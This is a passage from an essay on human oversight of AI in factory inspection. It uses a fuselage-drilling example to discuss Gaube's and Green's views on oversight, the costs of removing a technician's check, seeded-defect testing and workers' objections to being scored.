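| The technician interprets it correctly | The technician felt the burr and thought it acceptable | Ask for verdicts on ten burrs of known height |
| The technician is able to act | Only a supervisor may reject a panel | See who released recently flagged panels |
| The intervention is feasible | The next hole starts before anyone can stop the robot | Time it in a drill |

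Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for trends across many outputs. A plant can also test systemic oversight by adding a slow drift to a copy of the gauge records and counting the weeks until an engineer notices.

The framework sets no passing scores, and the researchers accept that methods for evaluating oversight still need work. They applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology, but not to a factory.

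### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, such as the risk scores that some American judges see before sentencing. He argues as follows:

1. Governments permit an algorithm with known flaws on condition that a person oversees it.
2. Most evidence suggests that people do this badly. They follow wrong advice and often override right advice.
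3. The harm therefore continues, but the policy has removed the pressure to fix the algorithm or drop it.
4. Officials and vendors take credit when the algorithm does well and point to the human overseer when it doesn't.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it can't change any decision, since it can only improve decisions by changing some of them.

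The same thing could happen at the fuselage panel. An engineer approves a drilling model that misplaces one hole in 100, but only because a technician will gauge the holes. The model is still approved a year later, when the technician is watching six robots and gauges only one hole in 20.

Green's second step is weaker in a factory, because a technician who doubts the AI can measure the hole, whereas no instrument can check a criminal sentence. The Siemens workers with heatmaps corrected nearly all the AI's errors. Green notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also objects that even good oversight would lend legitimacy to unjust uses of algorithms, which is a serious concern in policing but has little bearing on drilling.

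His remedy does suit factories. He wants an agency to show by experiment, before it adopts an algorithm, that people can oversee it, testing first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and to keep monitoring afterwards. In a plant, any approval that relies on a human check would have to state the assumed catch rate, and would lapse if tests with seeded errors showed a lower one.

### Whether to remove a human who lowers accuracy

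Green would keep people involved in some decisions. But he thinks a decision should be mainly or wholly automated if it needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, and that too much human involvement could make it worse. Measuring a hole's diameter fits that description well. One could easily extend this argument to say that a plant should remove any human check that lowers accuracy.

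Accuracy is the wrong test, however, because it counts all errors equally. In the earlier example of 10,000 parts, having a technician review every part raised total errors from 203 to 684. It cut escapes from five to one but added 485 false rejects, or about 121 for each escape prevented. With the same accuracy, a technician can be worth keeping in one plant and not in another, depending on what a false reject costs. If it means only a second gauge reading, the review is well worth doing. If it means scrapping a $5,000 part, preventing each escape costs about $600,000, far more than the $100,000 cost of an escape in the example about stopping the line.

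A poor result may also be due to the interface, as it probably was for the Siemens workers who had no heatmaps, so a plant should try to fix the check before removing it.

Defenders of the human check have three replies that a test on known defects can't settle. One is that people catch failures nobody foresaw. Suppose removing the check saves $200,000 a year, and an unforeseen fault that would cost $10 million has a 5% chance of occurring each year. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so the check pays for itself if the technician would catch the fault at least 40% of the time. A plant can roughly estimate that rate by seeding defects of kinds new to both the technicians and the model, and by looking up who first noticed each new type of fault in recent years. This reply is stronger if technicians found most of them than if later stations and customers did. Neither method can test how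 well technicians catch failures that are truly unprecedented, so a plant has some reason to keep a person involved even when the check appears to cost slightly more than it saves.

Another reply is that technicians who check parts learn how the process goes wrong and help improve it. A plant can test this by counting the process changes that began with something a technician noticed. But people can gain the same knowledge by measuring a sample of parts and investigating rejects, without making the final decision on every part.

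Accountability is the least convincing argument for keeping the technician's sign-off, because the engineer who approved the model could answer for a bad hole instead. If a test with deliberately seeded bad holes shows that the technician misses nine in ten, the signature identifies who is responsible but does very little to stop bad holes from getting through.

A plant that has run the comparison could reasonably end routine human review of hole diameters, but people should still sample the output and be able to stop the robot. Human checks for burrs and rough walls should stay until something demonstrably better replaces them.

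### Workers' objections to being tested

Technicians may reasonably dislike these tests, because planted faults can feel like a trap and scores collected to assess the checkpoint can end up in pay reviews. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores on projected threat images, and EU rules require extra training for anyone who scores below a threshold.

Technicians have good statistical grounds to object to individual scores. In the last six months of the airport study, a screener had to see 324 images to get a score with a reliability of 0.8, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. A technician who catches 48 of 60 seeds has a measured rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 88%. Docking that person's bonus because a colleague caught 51 would be close to random. Penalties would also encourage technicians to tell each other where the seeds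 are, which would ruin the test.

A fair programme would tell everyone that seeding takes place, but not when. The airport screeners also knew that the system was monitoring them. Managers would see results by shift pattern, defect type and number of robots per person, while individual results would go only to the technician concerned. Seeding requires only a record of what happened to the part, so the plant need not film people or track their eyes. In Germany, works councils have a legal say over technical systems that monitor employees' performance, and plants elsewhere would also be sensible to involve workers' representatives early.

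If results were completely anonymous, the plant could not help a technician who misses 12 of 15 seeds. That person may need glasses or may never have learned to recognize a burr by touch. With the technician's knowledge, an independent quality engineer could see such results and offer a longer bench test before anyone draws conclusions. Seeding can also help technicians argue for more staff. A catch rate that falls from 85% with three robots per person to 60% with six would be stronger evidence than a complaint about workload.
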